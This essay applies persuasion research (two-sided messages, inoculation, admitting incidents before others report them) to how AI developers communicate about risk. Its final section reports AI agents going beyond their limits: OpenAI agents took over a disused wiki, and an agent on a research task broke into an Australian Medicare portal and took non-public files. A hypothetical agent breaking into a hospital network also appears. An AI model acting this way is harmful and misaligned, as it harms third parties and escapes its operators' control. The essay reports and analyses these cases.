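AI developers also address people who think the danger is imaginary. Some research suggests that such people respond well to a speaker who acknowledges their view. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026) cites a study in which two-sided corrections of misinformation worked especially well on people who believed the misinformation more strongly, partly because they appreciated having their view acknowledged. Hernandez and colleagues cite work by Xu and Petty, who found that refutational messages made people with strong beliefs more open to information on the other side.

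*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports less encouraging results from three experiments with a total of 1,124 believers in homeopathy. The two-sided messages said both that individual studies had found homeopathy effective and that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the last experiment, which had 516 participants, one group read only about the evidence as a whole. This one-sided message led the largest share of people to give up their belief, and three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse.

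The exception put the favourable studies first, then asked participants how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy before telling them its overall findings. People who have just called a field trustworthy may find it awkward to reject its overall conclusion. With this question, putting the favourable studies first rather than last raised the share of participants who ended up disbelieving in homeopathy by 18 percentage points. Without it, the order made no significant difference. Readers of a company's statement are not asked such a question partway through, so the versions without it are the better guide to the statement's likely effect, and both did worse than the one-sided text.

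These findings do not directly contradict Xu and Petty's, because people can become more open to a view without adopting it. The homeopathy texts also gave believers real evidence for their side and answered it only by pointing to the rest of the evidence. Explaining what was wrong with the favourable studies might have worked better. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to tell doubters that some experts consider catastrophe far-fetched and reply only that many others are worried. The homeopathy results suggest that leaving out the doubting experts would persuade more of these readers, though it would tell them less about expert opinion.

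In the pooled results, two-sided messages are more effective than one-sided messages only when they answer the objections they raise, and even then only on average. Some research papers still claim, without these qualifications, that two-sided messages are more effective. *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines* (Okuno, Arai and colleagues, 2022), for example, begins with that claim.

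### Which conclusion a warning supports

Whether a point counts as an objection depends on what the speaker is arguing for. "Our model is dangerous" is an objection to "buy our model" but supports "regulate models like ours". To make a call for regulation two-sided, an experimenter would have to add a different point, such as the cost of compliance or the chance that foreign competitors will ignore the rules. AI's benefits could also serve as an objection in a call for strict limits.

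Most public statements by AI developers bear on several conclusions at once, including what the law should be, whether to buy the product and whether to trust the company. The same text can therefore be one-sided about the law and two-sided about the product. It also matters whether readers take a warning as an advertisement or as an argument for a policy, because O'Keefe found different patterns inside and outside advertising. Three real warnings differ widely on these points.

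The 2023 statement on extinction is the simplest case. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk should be a global priority and includes no opposing argument, so it is one-sided advocacy. As an advertisement for AI products, it would raise a grave objection and leave it unanswered. But it names no product and contains no request to buy one, so only a reader who shares Griffin's suspicion that it was marketing would read it that way.

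ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes is much closer to advertising, since it contains no argument for any law and appears beside the product, where users read it while deciding how far to rely on the answers. As part of an invitation to use ChatGPT, it is a nonrefutational admission of a fairly minor fault, much like the cable company's remark about its channels. It differs in that it also contains practical advice to check the answers, and people who see it every day may stop noticing it.

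Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is harder to classify. Its case for slowing down is refutational. Amodei answers one objection, that developers would lose their commercial advantage, by arguing that they would keep it if they slowed down together. He also admits to incidents at Anthropic and commits to letting in outside evaluators, which at least partly answers doubts about whether to trust the company. Readers interested in AI policy will probably see the essay as an argument about the law, but those who know that Anthropic was about to sell shares may see it as a company promoting itself. By O'Keefe's account of advertising, an admission should impress this second group more because they did not expect it.

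That last prediction holds only if readers see the admission as a drawback, because Kelley's explanation depends on the speaker having no commercial reason to make the admission. When Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release, a suspicious reader could take the danger as a boast about the model's power. The wish to sell would then explain the warning, and the reader would have no reason to find the company more honest. The jacket advertisement has a milder version of the same problem, because saying that the jacket is heavy may also suggest that it is warm.

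### What the research predicts for AI warnings

The table gives predictions based on these experiments. Each row compares a two-sided message with a one-sided version that leaves out the risk or objection. The figures show how often, in 100 random pairs of one reader from each version, the reader of the two-sided message would be the more favourable.

| Two-sided message | Trust in the company | Support for regulation | Demand |
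|---|---|---|---|
| Sales message admits a moderate risk and leaves it unanswered | Higher, mainly among people who distrust advertising | No prediction | About the same on average; higher among people who distrust advertising |
| Sales message admits a moderate risk and explains the safeguard | Same or slightly higher | No prediction | Perhaps slightly higher (up to about 55) |
| Sales message admits a catastrophic risk and leaves it unanswered | Unclear | No prediction | Lower, if buyers see the risk as a fault in the product |
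| Call for regulation raises an objection and leaves it unanswered | No gain | Slightly lower (about 47) | No prediction |
| Call for regulation raises an objection and answers it | Slightly higher | Slightly higher (about 55) | No prediction |

The predictions about regulation have the best support, because many of the experiments outside advertising tested arguments about contested issues. The prediction about sales messages that explain a safeguard has weaker support, because two-sided advertisements usually concede a weakness without arguing against it. All the figures are averages. By the rough calculation above, about a quarter of the calls for regulation that answer an objection would win less support than their one-sided versions.

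The trust column assumes that trust moves with credibility, which is what the experiments measured. Credibility is whether people believe the speaker or the message. Trust in an AI developer also includes confidence that it will handle a dangerous technology well. Credibility and trust can move in opposite directions, since a person who fully believes an executive's warning that "we could lose control" has a good reason to want someone else in charge. The two are more likely to move together when the admitted fault is small.

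Several cells have no prediction because no matching experiment exists. Estimating how a call for regulation affects demand would require comparing it with a version that left out the danger. That version would give little reason to regulate, so the two would differ in far more than sidedness. Sales messages raise a similar problem for the regulation column. A buyer who learns of a risk from an advertisement may start to favour regulation, but the advertisement was not arguing for or against it, so the sidedness experiments do not apply.

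The prediction that a catastrophic risk lowers demand is also uncertain. A heavy jacket burdens only the person who buys it, while an AI catastrophe would harm people who had never used the product. A customer who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and barely reduces the danger. Customers could therefore believe the warning, dislike the company for taking the risk and keep paying. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and the advertising experiments did not test drawbacks of this kind.

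The sidedness experiments also don't cover inoculation, in which a speaker raises a weak form of an objection so that people will resist a stronger form later. They mostly measured opinions soon after people read a message, before any critic had replied.

The main limit on all these predictions is that they leave out the option of staying silent. Suppose that people who read nothing rate their trust in a developer at 60 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A one-sided call for regulation, full of frightening examples, lowers the average to 52. A refutational version raises trust relative to the one-sided version by an effect of r = 0.08, bringing the average to about 55. Researchers comparing the two texts would correctly report that answering objections increases trust, but trust would still be about five points lower than if the company had published nothing.

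An experiment can measure a text's full effect if some participants read no message. In the first homeopathy experiment, a two-sided message raised the share of people who disbelieved in homeopathy by 19 or 35 percentage points, depending on the order, compared with a group that read nothing about it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment in which information about risks lowered 500 participants' trust in language models as a source of health information, but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on the models.

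## Inoculation: whether early warnings protect a company from later criticism

Inoculation theory, which psychologists developed in the early 1960s, applies the idea behind vaccines to opinions. According to the theory, people who have heard a weak version of an argument and its refutation should be better at resisting the strong version. By the same logic, if an AI developer raises the dangers of its products early and explains what it is doing about them, later criticism may do less damage.

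*Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes two main mechanisms, threat and refutation. Suppose a customer thinks well of an AI developer, and the company tells her that critics will soon accuse it of rushing models to market. She realises that her good opinion may come under attack, which researchers call threat, although it is closer to a motive for defending the opinion than to fear. The company then refutes a short version of the accusation, perhaps by describing its tests. She now has a reply ready and has seen how to construct others. When a newspaper later makes the accusation in full, she argues with the article as she reads it, and her opinion of the company falls less than it otherwise would.

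The company's message in this example is a refutational two-sided message. On average, such messages persuade slightly better than one-sided ones. Inoculation researchers, however, are less interested in what people think right after reading the message. They later argue against that opinion and measure how much of it remains.

### McGuire's experiment on health beliefs

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire used four health beliefs that students accepted as obvious, including that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and see a doctor once a year. People seldom hear anyone dispute such beliefs, so McGuire expected the students to be confident in them but badly prepared to defend them against counterarguments.

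The 168 participants, psychology students at the University of Illinois, thought they were trying out a test of analytic thinking. They spent five minutes on each message, which was about 600 words long, and underlined its main points. A supportive message gave two arguments for a belief. A refutational message mentioned two arguments against the belief, for example that annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and rebutted both. An attack on the belief then developed either the two arguments the student had just seen refuted or two new ones. At the end, students rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

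The average rating was 12.44 without any message. An attack with no defence lowered it by 2.50 points, to 9.94. The table shows the averages when students read a defence before the attack.

| Defence before the attack | Attack repeats the refuted arguments | Attack uses new arguments |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive message | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational message | 12.16 | 9.96 |
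| Both messages | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The refutational message alone prevented about 89% of the loss of belief when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but almost none when the arguments were new. Students who had read both messages lost only about half as much belief to new arguments as undefended students did. McGuire thought the refutation made students less confident, so they took the supporting arguments seriously. On this evidence, a company that answers one accusation remains vulnerable to a different one unless it also gives people reasons to think well of it.

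The supportive message had the largest immediate effect, raising agreement to 13.48 before any attack, but it gave the least protection when the attack came. A company that surveys the public straight after a reassuring campaign could therefore mistake reassurance for its best defence against later criticism.

McGuire also gave some students the defence after the attack, and it worked about as well as when it came first, so the experiment does not show that an early answer is more convincing than a late one. But the experiment took place in one two-hour session, so everyone who read the attack also read the reply. Outside the laboratory, many people who see an accusation never see the company's answer, which is a practical reason for answering early.

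The defences did not have to be true either. McGuire told the students afterwards that the researchers had written the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes", without necessarily considering the evidence. A company can therefore produce resistance to criticism through persuasion, without disclosing anything.

### The average effect and how long it lasts

In 2010 Banas and Rains published a meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation. It compared inoculated people with people who received no treatment in 43 cases and with people who read a supportive message in 20. On average, inoculated people resisted the attack better than either group. Inoculation also protected them about equally well against arguments the message had refuted and against new ones, which McGuire's refutational message had not done. Compton and colleagues call this wider protection an "umbrella".

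The meta-analysis found no significant support for two other predictions, that resistance increases with the threat a message produces and with the reader's involvement, meaning how much the subject matters to them. The result on threat is inconclusive because, as Einwiller and Johar (2013) point out in *Countering accusations with inoculation*, the meta-analysis had little statistical power to detect a difference. Still, it gives a company no reason to think that a more frightening warning will protect it better.

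Resistance was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately after the message, but it declined after two weeks. Compton and colleagues describe a later experiment on climate change that found no significant decline after one week, while the effect of a plain statement of the scientific consensus fell by about half. They suggest that people eventually forget the arguments or lose interest in defending their view, and that occasional "booster" messages can help.

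Banas and Rains made two statistical choices that affect how to read their averages. They corrected for measurement error, the random noise in people's answers to questionnaires. Noise increases the spread of scores and so makes d smaller. The usual correction is

corrected d = observed d / √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.80, an observed d of 0.40 becomes 0.45. The corrected figure is a better estimate of the effect on the underlying attitude, but it is larger than the difference a company would see in its own survey.

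They also used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. If the true effects vary, the model gives large studies too much weight and makes the average look too precise. In the earlier invented example of forty experiments, the confidence interval for the average rise in trust was 2.3 to 5.7 points. With a fixed-effect model, it would be 3.4 to 4.6, and the results couldn't be used to calculate how often a new message is likely to fail.

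Meta-analyses since 2023 mostly concern inoculation against misinformation, not against criticism of a company. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants, most of whom rated true and false news items or social media posts. Inoculation made false items less believable (d = −0.36) and true items slightly more believable (d = 0.20). The variation between studies implies a prediction interval of about −1.1 to 0.4 for false items, so some inoculation messages probably make falsehoods more believable. In 35 of the 42 studies, researchers measured the effect immediately.

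These figures should be read with some caution. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) criticised Lu and colleagues' methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, and the journal has published a correction. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants, also measured whether people believed misleading content and would share it. Neither meta-analysis measured trust in an organisation under attack.

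*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes giving people direct experience of AI's failures so that they learn to resist its errors. If that works, a developer's examples of its chatbot's mistakes could make users more careful with the chatbot, whether or not the examples help the company's reputation.

### Companies that answer an accusation in advance

Experiments on corporate crises are closer to the case of an AI developer. In a 2004 study summarised by Einwiller and Johar, Wan and Pfau tested messages that a company sends before a crisis. The messages protected the company among people who already had a favourable attitude to it, but not among those who were neutral or hostile. A supportive message also reduced belief in the accusation. If no crisis came, the supportive message could be the better choice, presumably because inoculation exposed people to a complaint they might never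 have heard otherwise.

Wigley, in *Relative effectiveness of bolstering and inoculation approaches in crisis communication*, used a real company and a real crisis, and found no such drawback. When there was no crisis, inoculated participants gave the company's reputation a higher rating than the control group did, and had more favourable attitudes towards the company and stronger intentions to buy. After the crisis, inoculation protected the company's reputation, but messages that praised the company or described its social responsibility protected it equally well. None of the messages protected attitudes towards the company, and only the social responsibility message increased intentions to buy. Refuting the criticism in advance therefore had no clear advantage over positive messages about the company.

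Praise can also backfire. In *Corporate advertising as inoculation against negative news* (2002), people who saw a negative news report and an advertisement promoting the organisation's image had a lower final opinion of the organisation than people who saw only the report. Participants' initial opinion was the best predictor of their final opinion.

Other results favour inoculation. Boman (2023) found in an experiment with 534 participants that inoculation protected an organisation from a disinformation campaign better than no response did. *Using an inoculation message approach to promote public confidence in protective agencies* (2016) reports a four-phase experiment with 355 members of a consumer panel. A message sent before an act of political violence increased belief that government agencies could prevent such acts and limit the harm. Like many AI warnings, the message described a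 frightening possibility and the organisation trying to prevent it. But an AI developer, unlike those agencies, helps create the danger it warns about.

A developer's call for regulation is more like issue advertising, in which a company pays to argue for its position on a public question, than like a retailer's answer to a complaint. In experiments from the 1990s, issue advertising helped people who already agreed with the company keep their opinions when they later read an attack from the other side. It also protected the company's credibility. A developer's essay could similarly help supporters of AI regulation resist the argument that regulation costs too much, without winning over opponents.

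### People who already distrust the company

Inoculation is called therapeutic when the audience already holds the view that the message is meant to counter. Compton and colleagues report encouraging results for therapeutic inoculation against scientific misinformation, which would matter to AI developers because many of the people they address are already suspicious of them. Wan and Pfau's results suggest that inoculation messages don't work on a company's opponents, but Einwiller and Johar found the opposite.

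Their experiment used a real electronics discounter, which they call Media Discount. Consumer advocates had accused it of advertising bargains to attract customers but stocking too few of the advertised products. The researchers first measured how strongly members of an online panel identified with the shop, with questions such as whether it shared their values. Participants then saw one of two advertisements, or none. Both explained how the shop planned its stock, but the refutational one began by acknowledging the criticism. Ten days later, participants read the accusation in what looked like a newspaper article. The table shows how their attitudes changed on a seven-point scale.

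| Participants | Refutational advertisement | Supportive advertisement | No advertisement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Least identified with the shop | −0.23 | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Most identified with the shop | −0.52 | −0.39 | −0.25 |

Among the shop's opponents, the refutational advertisement prevented about three quarters of the fall. Opponents who saw it also rated themselves less likely to spread the accusation, at 4.05 out of 7 compared with 5.29 for opponents who had seen no advertisement. The differences among supporters were not significant.

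Einwiller and Johar suggest that opponents enjoy reading about a company's failings, so an advertisement that begins with a complaint gets their attention and they go on to read the company's answer. Consistent with this, opponents who had seen the refutational advertisement could think of more arguments against the accusation, and these arguments accounted for part of the effect.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The analysis covered 136 people in six groups. It left out the middle half of the panel, who neither identified strongly with the shop nor rejected it. Average identification was low, so the "supporters" included people who scored only 3.6 out of 7. The accusation was also legally unfounded, since the shop had won the lawsuit over it. Einwiller and Johar warn that weak answers might backfire, and they recommend inoculation only against false accusations.

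### How well AI warnings fit the conditions

Suppose a developer publishes an essay about the dangers of AI, and six months later one of its agents breaks into a hospital network. Critics say the company knew its agents were dangerous and released them anyway. The essay could have inoculated people against this charge only if they already had a favorable opinion of the company, and if the essay answered the charge recently enough for them to remember the answer.

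The first requirement is probably not met for AI developers. McGuire's students had hardly ever heard anyone question the value of brushing their teeth. Few people can be as sure that an AI developer acts responsibly, and newspaper readers have been reading criticism of these companies since at least 2023. Regular users who have never thought of their chatbot as risky may be closer to McGuire's students, but they trust the product and may not trust the company.

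Most warnings also do not answer the accusation that critics are likely to make. The 2023 statement on extinction and ChatGPT's notice about mistakes do not respond to any accusation. Amodei's September 2026 essay comes closer, since a reader could cite its admissions and its promise of outside evaluators against a charge of secrecy. These are less useful against the charge that the company should not have built the system at all.

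Unlike the electronics shop, which could deny that it had run out of bargains, a developer that has warned about its own products cannot deny that they are dangerous. It can inoculate people only against narrower charges, such as that it skipped its tests, and only if those charges are false. When an accusation is true, crisis researchers generally recommend admitting the fault before anyone else reports it, which works differently from inoculation.

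The warning may also be too strong to inoculate. Compton and colleagues explain that the weakened attack must be strong enough to motivate a defence without overwhelming it. A company that says its technology might end humanity arguably makes a harsher case against itself than most of its critics do.

AI companies' risk warnings do draw attacks, often immediately. In September 2026, many people came across the warnings and the suspicion about the companies' motives in the same news story. McGuire's results suggest that a good answer can still work after an attack, if people read it.

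An incident is harder to prepare for because nobody knows when it will come. If it comes six months after a warning, that is far beyond the two weeks after which resistance declined in the meta-analysis. Repeated warnings could act as boosters, but only if the company also repeats its answers to criticism, such as how it tests its models.

For the hospital incident, conventional inoculation therefore predicts that trust will fall less among people who liked the company and had read its answer to the charge in the previous two weeks or so. If they read the essay six months earlier, it should make little difference. Therapeutic inoculation predicts that a recent and convincing answer will also limit the fall among the company's opponents, though Wan and Pfau's results count against this. Both predictions assume that the charge is false. If the essay only described the danger, inoculation theory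 gives no reason to expect any protection.

### Critics can inoculate the public too

Critics of AI developers also give early warnings. In 2023, for example, Griffin complained that the talk of extinction worked as marketing. Readers who accept that complaint already have an explanation for a developer's next warning. In the terms of inoculation theory, the complaint protects their distrust of AI companies, and the attack is whatever the companies say next.

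A short message of this kind can be effective. Compton and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues with 2,167 Americans. Some saw a misleading petition in which 31,000 supposed scientists denied there was evidence of human-caused global warming. On its own, the petition reduced people's estimates of scientific agreement (d = 0.48). Some participants first read that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement, and that 97% of climate scientists in fact agree. This brief message protected their estimates (d = 0.33). A more detailed message, which added that the signatories included the Spice Girls and that 31,000 people amounted to 0.3% of US science graduates, worked better (d = 0.75).

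The claim that "AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products" is similar to the brief message because it attributes a motive and a tactic to the speaker. It also doesn't need updating for each new warning. Cook and colleagues protected people against the same petition by explaining the tactic of using fake experts, without mentioning the petition. Similarly, the charge of fear-based marketing applies equally to a warning about extinction, a report of a real break-in and a model that a company holds back.

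The climate messages defended a well-supported conclusion, but a charge about motive can also turn people against a true warning. Boman recounts an early campaign that urged Americans to use paper cups instead of dipping shared tin cups into well buckets, to limit the spread of disease. The Public Cup Vendor Company, later renamed Dixie Cup, founded the campaign without revealing its role. Its motive was commercial, but the health advice was sound, and someone who had learned to dismiss any health scare that sells a product would have kept sharing cups.

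A developer could answer the charge of fear-based marketing before critics make it, but critics can also attack that defence in advance. In 2013, Banas and Miller warned people about an inoculation message before they read it, and found that the message then protected them less. Whichever side reaches an audience first may therefore have an advantage, and by 2026 many people had been hearing the critics' charge for three years.

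It matters a great deal whether such messages make people better at recognising exaggeration or just less willing to believe anything. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, which was developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Suppose a reader believes 80% of honest warnings and 40% of exaggerated ones. The ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(share of honest warnings believed) − z(share of exaggerated warnings believed),

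where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. After reading about fear-based marketing, the reader believes 60% of honest warnings and 20% of exaggerated ones. It looks like progress, because exaggeration now succeeds half as often. But d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), which is still 1.09. The reader has become more suspicious without becoming any more discerning, and now rejects twice as many honest warnings as before.

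Two large analyses of misinformation experiments have conflicting results on which of these happens. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* used 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation left discrimination unchanged and made people more likely to call any item false. Financial incentives for accuracy did improve discrimination. The two analyses covered different sets of treatments, which may explain some of the conflict.

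Even the more favourable result may not apply to AI. Participants in these experiments learned to recognise manipulation in items that researchers had already sorted into reliable and unreliable. Nobody can sort forecasts of AI catastrophe that way yet. People who hear a developer accused of fear-based marketing also learn to judge its warnings by their source, which is the same for honest warnings and exaggerated ones. They therefore seem more likely to become generally suspicious than to get better at telling the two apart.

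After the hospital break-in, people who had accepted the charge should be harder for the company to win back than people who had never heard it. If the company says that it had warned of exactly this, or uses the incident to call for regulation, they will tend to dismiss that as more marketing. The hospital's account would be harder for them to dismiss, because the hospital has nothing to sell. It could persuade them that the danger was real without raising their trust in the company. It could even lower that trust, since the company would now appear to have known about the danger and sold the product anyway.

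## Admitting incidents before others report them

Suppose the developer in the hospital example learns of the break-in before anyone outside the company does. It can announce the incident, or keep quiet and hope that neither the hospital nor a journalist finds out. It faced no such choice when it wrote its essay on the dangers of AI, because the essay warned of things that might happen, which other people can rarely report first. An incident has already happened, often to people who could report it themselves. Warnings based on unpublished test results are a partial exception, because an employee could leak the results.

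Lawyers and psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people reveal damaging facts about themselves before someone else does. The Public Relations Society of America's *Why the ‘Stealing Thunder Theory’ of Crisis Comms Requires Focus and Intent* describes it as a tool that advisers have used for decades.

### Why confessing first might help

Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that a company gains credibility by volunteering bad news, for the same reason that Kelley's car seller looks honest when admitting a flaw.

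Admitting an incident first may also make it less newsworthy. People tend to value information more when it is scarce or secret, and a reporter has less of a scoop if the company has already published the details of a break-in.

Admitting an incident first may also make it seem less serious. Readers who learn of it from an exposé may wonder why the company hid it and conclude that it must have been very bad. If the company volunteers the same facts, readers may assume that it had little to hide.

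If a confession works by making the company more credible, people may also believe what the company says about the danger. If it works by making the incident seem trivial, they may judge the danger less accurately than they would have after an exposé, even though the company told the truth.

### Experiments on companies and politicians

The early evidence came from mock trials. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) describes research by Williams and colleagues in which jurors trusted a defendant more, and were less likely to convict, when the defence revealed incriminating evidence before the prosecution did. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2005 test of this tactic, known as stealing thunder, by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen among the studies in which people judged wrongdoers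 more favourably when they confessed than when someone else exposed them.

Fennis and Stroebe ran three experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 65 students read a news story about a cholesterol drug that could cause headaches. Some read that the manufacturer, an invented company, had announced the side effect at a press conference, while the others read that an outside agency had exposed it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read that the company had announced the side effect itself, 59% ordered the health check, compared with 13% of the others. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points.

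The other two experiments also varied the company's reputation. Seventy-one students read about a chemical company that had polluted the Rhine, and another 74 read about an insurer that had rejected justified claims. Both companies were real, but the researchers gave each either a good or a bad history. The table shows how trustworthy students found the companies, from 1 to 5.

| Company | Company confessed | Someone else revealed it |
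|---|---:|---:|
| Chemical company, bad history | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| Chemical company, good history | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| Insurer, bad history | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| Insurer, good history | 3.01 | 3.16 |

Confessing helped only the companies with a bad history, and for the insurer the gain was barely statistically significant. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people do not expect candour from such companies, so a confession surprises them. Confessing also improved students' overall opinion of the badly regarded insurer. Greater trust explained only part of this extra benefit, since controlling for students' ratings of the insurer's trustworthiness reduced it by only about a fifth.

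*Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), a University of Twente experiment with 273 people, reports that after a confession, people trusted companies with a good reputation more than companies with a bad one. This is compatible with the insurer result, because the insurer with a good history also finished ahead of the one with a bad history, even though it gained nothing by confessing.

The Twente experiments conflict on which type of crisis confessing helps in. A product-harm crisis involves a faulty or dangerous product, while a moral-harm crisis involves wrongdoing by the company. *Should the shady steal thunder?* found that confessing worked better than waiting in a product-harm crisis. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018) tested 180 people and found that confessing had no advantage in a product-harm crisis but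 preserved trust in the brand in a moral-harm crisis. In Fennis and Stroebe's experiments, confessing helped both the drug company and the badly regarded insurer. The type of crisis is therefore a poor guide to whether a confession will work.

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues asked whether it helps to explain the confession. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian, a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Either a committee or Brian himself revealed the donation. In some versions, Brian added that he was confessing because he did not want to break the public's trust. In others, he described the extensive investigation that had uncovered the donation.

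On a nine-point scale, students rated Brian's trustworthiness at 3.76 when the committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he confessed without explanation. The rating rose to 5.63 when he explained why he was confessing and to 5.73 when he explained how he had found the problem. Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one.

The team then pooled this experiment with five others, some about a negligent doctor, for a total of 1,573 participants. On average, both explanations increased perceived trustworthiness and, more weakly, credibility, though not every experiment showed a significant benefit from each. Neither made Brian seem more expert. Whether he had made amends did not change the results.

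The paper reports the same effect size (r = 0.13) for confessing and for adding an explanation, probably by mistake. The test statistics, which divide each difference by its standard error, are 6.97 and 3.61, so the explanation added only about half as much. If the groups were of similar size, confessing raised trustworthiness by about 0.5 standard deviations compared with exposure by someone else, and an explanation added a further 0.27. On the 100-point trust scale of the earlier examples, that would be about ten points for confessing and five for explaining, compared with about three for answering objections in a persuasive message.

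Real explanations may not be as flattering as Brian's. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues point out that a wrongdoer may confess only because an employee threatened to go public, or may have found the problem by luck after neglecting routine checks. They do not expect such explanations to help.

Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that stealing thunder (admitting a problem before others report it) worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, but the benefit disappeared when they were. People strongly attached to the brand also responded better to the confession than others did.

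Lee also found that confession had no effect on how severe a crisis seemed. But *How to tell the crisis* (2025), a study of companies that report their own legal violations, found that perceived severity and anger helped explain the effect of self-reporting on attitudes, and that this depended on the company's record of social responsibility. It remains unclear whether a confession leaves people with a fair idea of how bad an incident was.

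### Confessing compared with keeping quiet

Most of these experiments compare a confession with exposure by someone else. A company that has just discovered an incident also has the option of silence, which may work. If admitting the incident would cost it *a* points of trust, exposure would cost it *e* points, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then confessing protects its reputation better than silence only when

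a < p × e, or p > a / e.

Suppose admitting an incident lowers trust in a company by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 20. Admitting it is then better for the company's reputation if the chance of exposure is above 50%. The experiments described above estimate the difference between these two losses, but every group in Fennis and Stroebe's study read bad news, so their results cannot show how large either loss was.

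One older experiment, a 1992 study by Baldwin that Fennis and Stroebe describe, did include such a group. People read about a politician who revealed his own scandal, one whose scandal a newspaper revealed, or one with no scandal. They liked the politician who confessed, and were willing to vote for him, almost as much as the one with no scandal. If that result held for companies, *a* would be small and confessing would often benefit them, but a single study of a politician is weak evidence for that.

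Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite work by Krylova and colleagues, who found that people who confess are more credible when a third party was unlikely to discover what they did. A company's confession is therefore most convincing when the company could most easily have stayed silent. But outsiders usually have to guess how likely discovery was, and the company has an interest in telling them that nobody would have found out.

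### OpenAI's incident reports and the Medicare breach

On 4 September 2026, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written thousands of posts on a disused German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The episode showed that outsiders could find at least some incidents for themselves.

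OpenAI published its framework for reporting AI agent incidents on 17 September, along with six cases. It described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave cases out. By mid-October its page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, but that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four cases it added that week until August or September, so part of the delay came from poor monitoring.

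Many of these reports resemble the confessions in the experiments more closely than the wiki episode does. Several describe behaviour during training that left traces mainly in OpenAI's internal records, where outsiders had little chance of finding it. Such admissions should be especially credible, according to Krylova and colleagues' finding. But OpenAI adopted the framework after the wiki exposure, so a sceptic could see it as an attempt to get ahead of further discoveries. Readers also cannot tell what share of the known incidents the 19 cases represent.

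The breach of an Australian government website is harder to classify. An OpenAI agent with a research task got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, including non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

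The agency therefore heard nothing for 83 days, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of them. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach to the public on 24 September, Australian time, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

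Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the breach before OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting it, because the facts might never have come out otherwise. The email described the weakness and offered supporting evidence, so the agency could then fix the problem. That made it useful disclosure, though it would have been much more useful in August.

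The public, however, heard the news from a head of government who was complaining about the company. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", a phrase Kobie (2026) quotes in the headline of an *IT Pro* report. OpenAI had admitted the breach to the victim but got the publicity of a company that someone else had exposed. None of the experiments described above tested this combination.

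Going public sooner would also have had drawbacks. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. An announcement before the agency had fixed the weakness could also have helped other attackers. The victim of a breach may therefore need a company to wait, even when the company would benefit from reporting the incident first.

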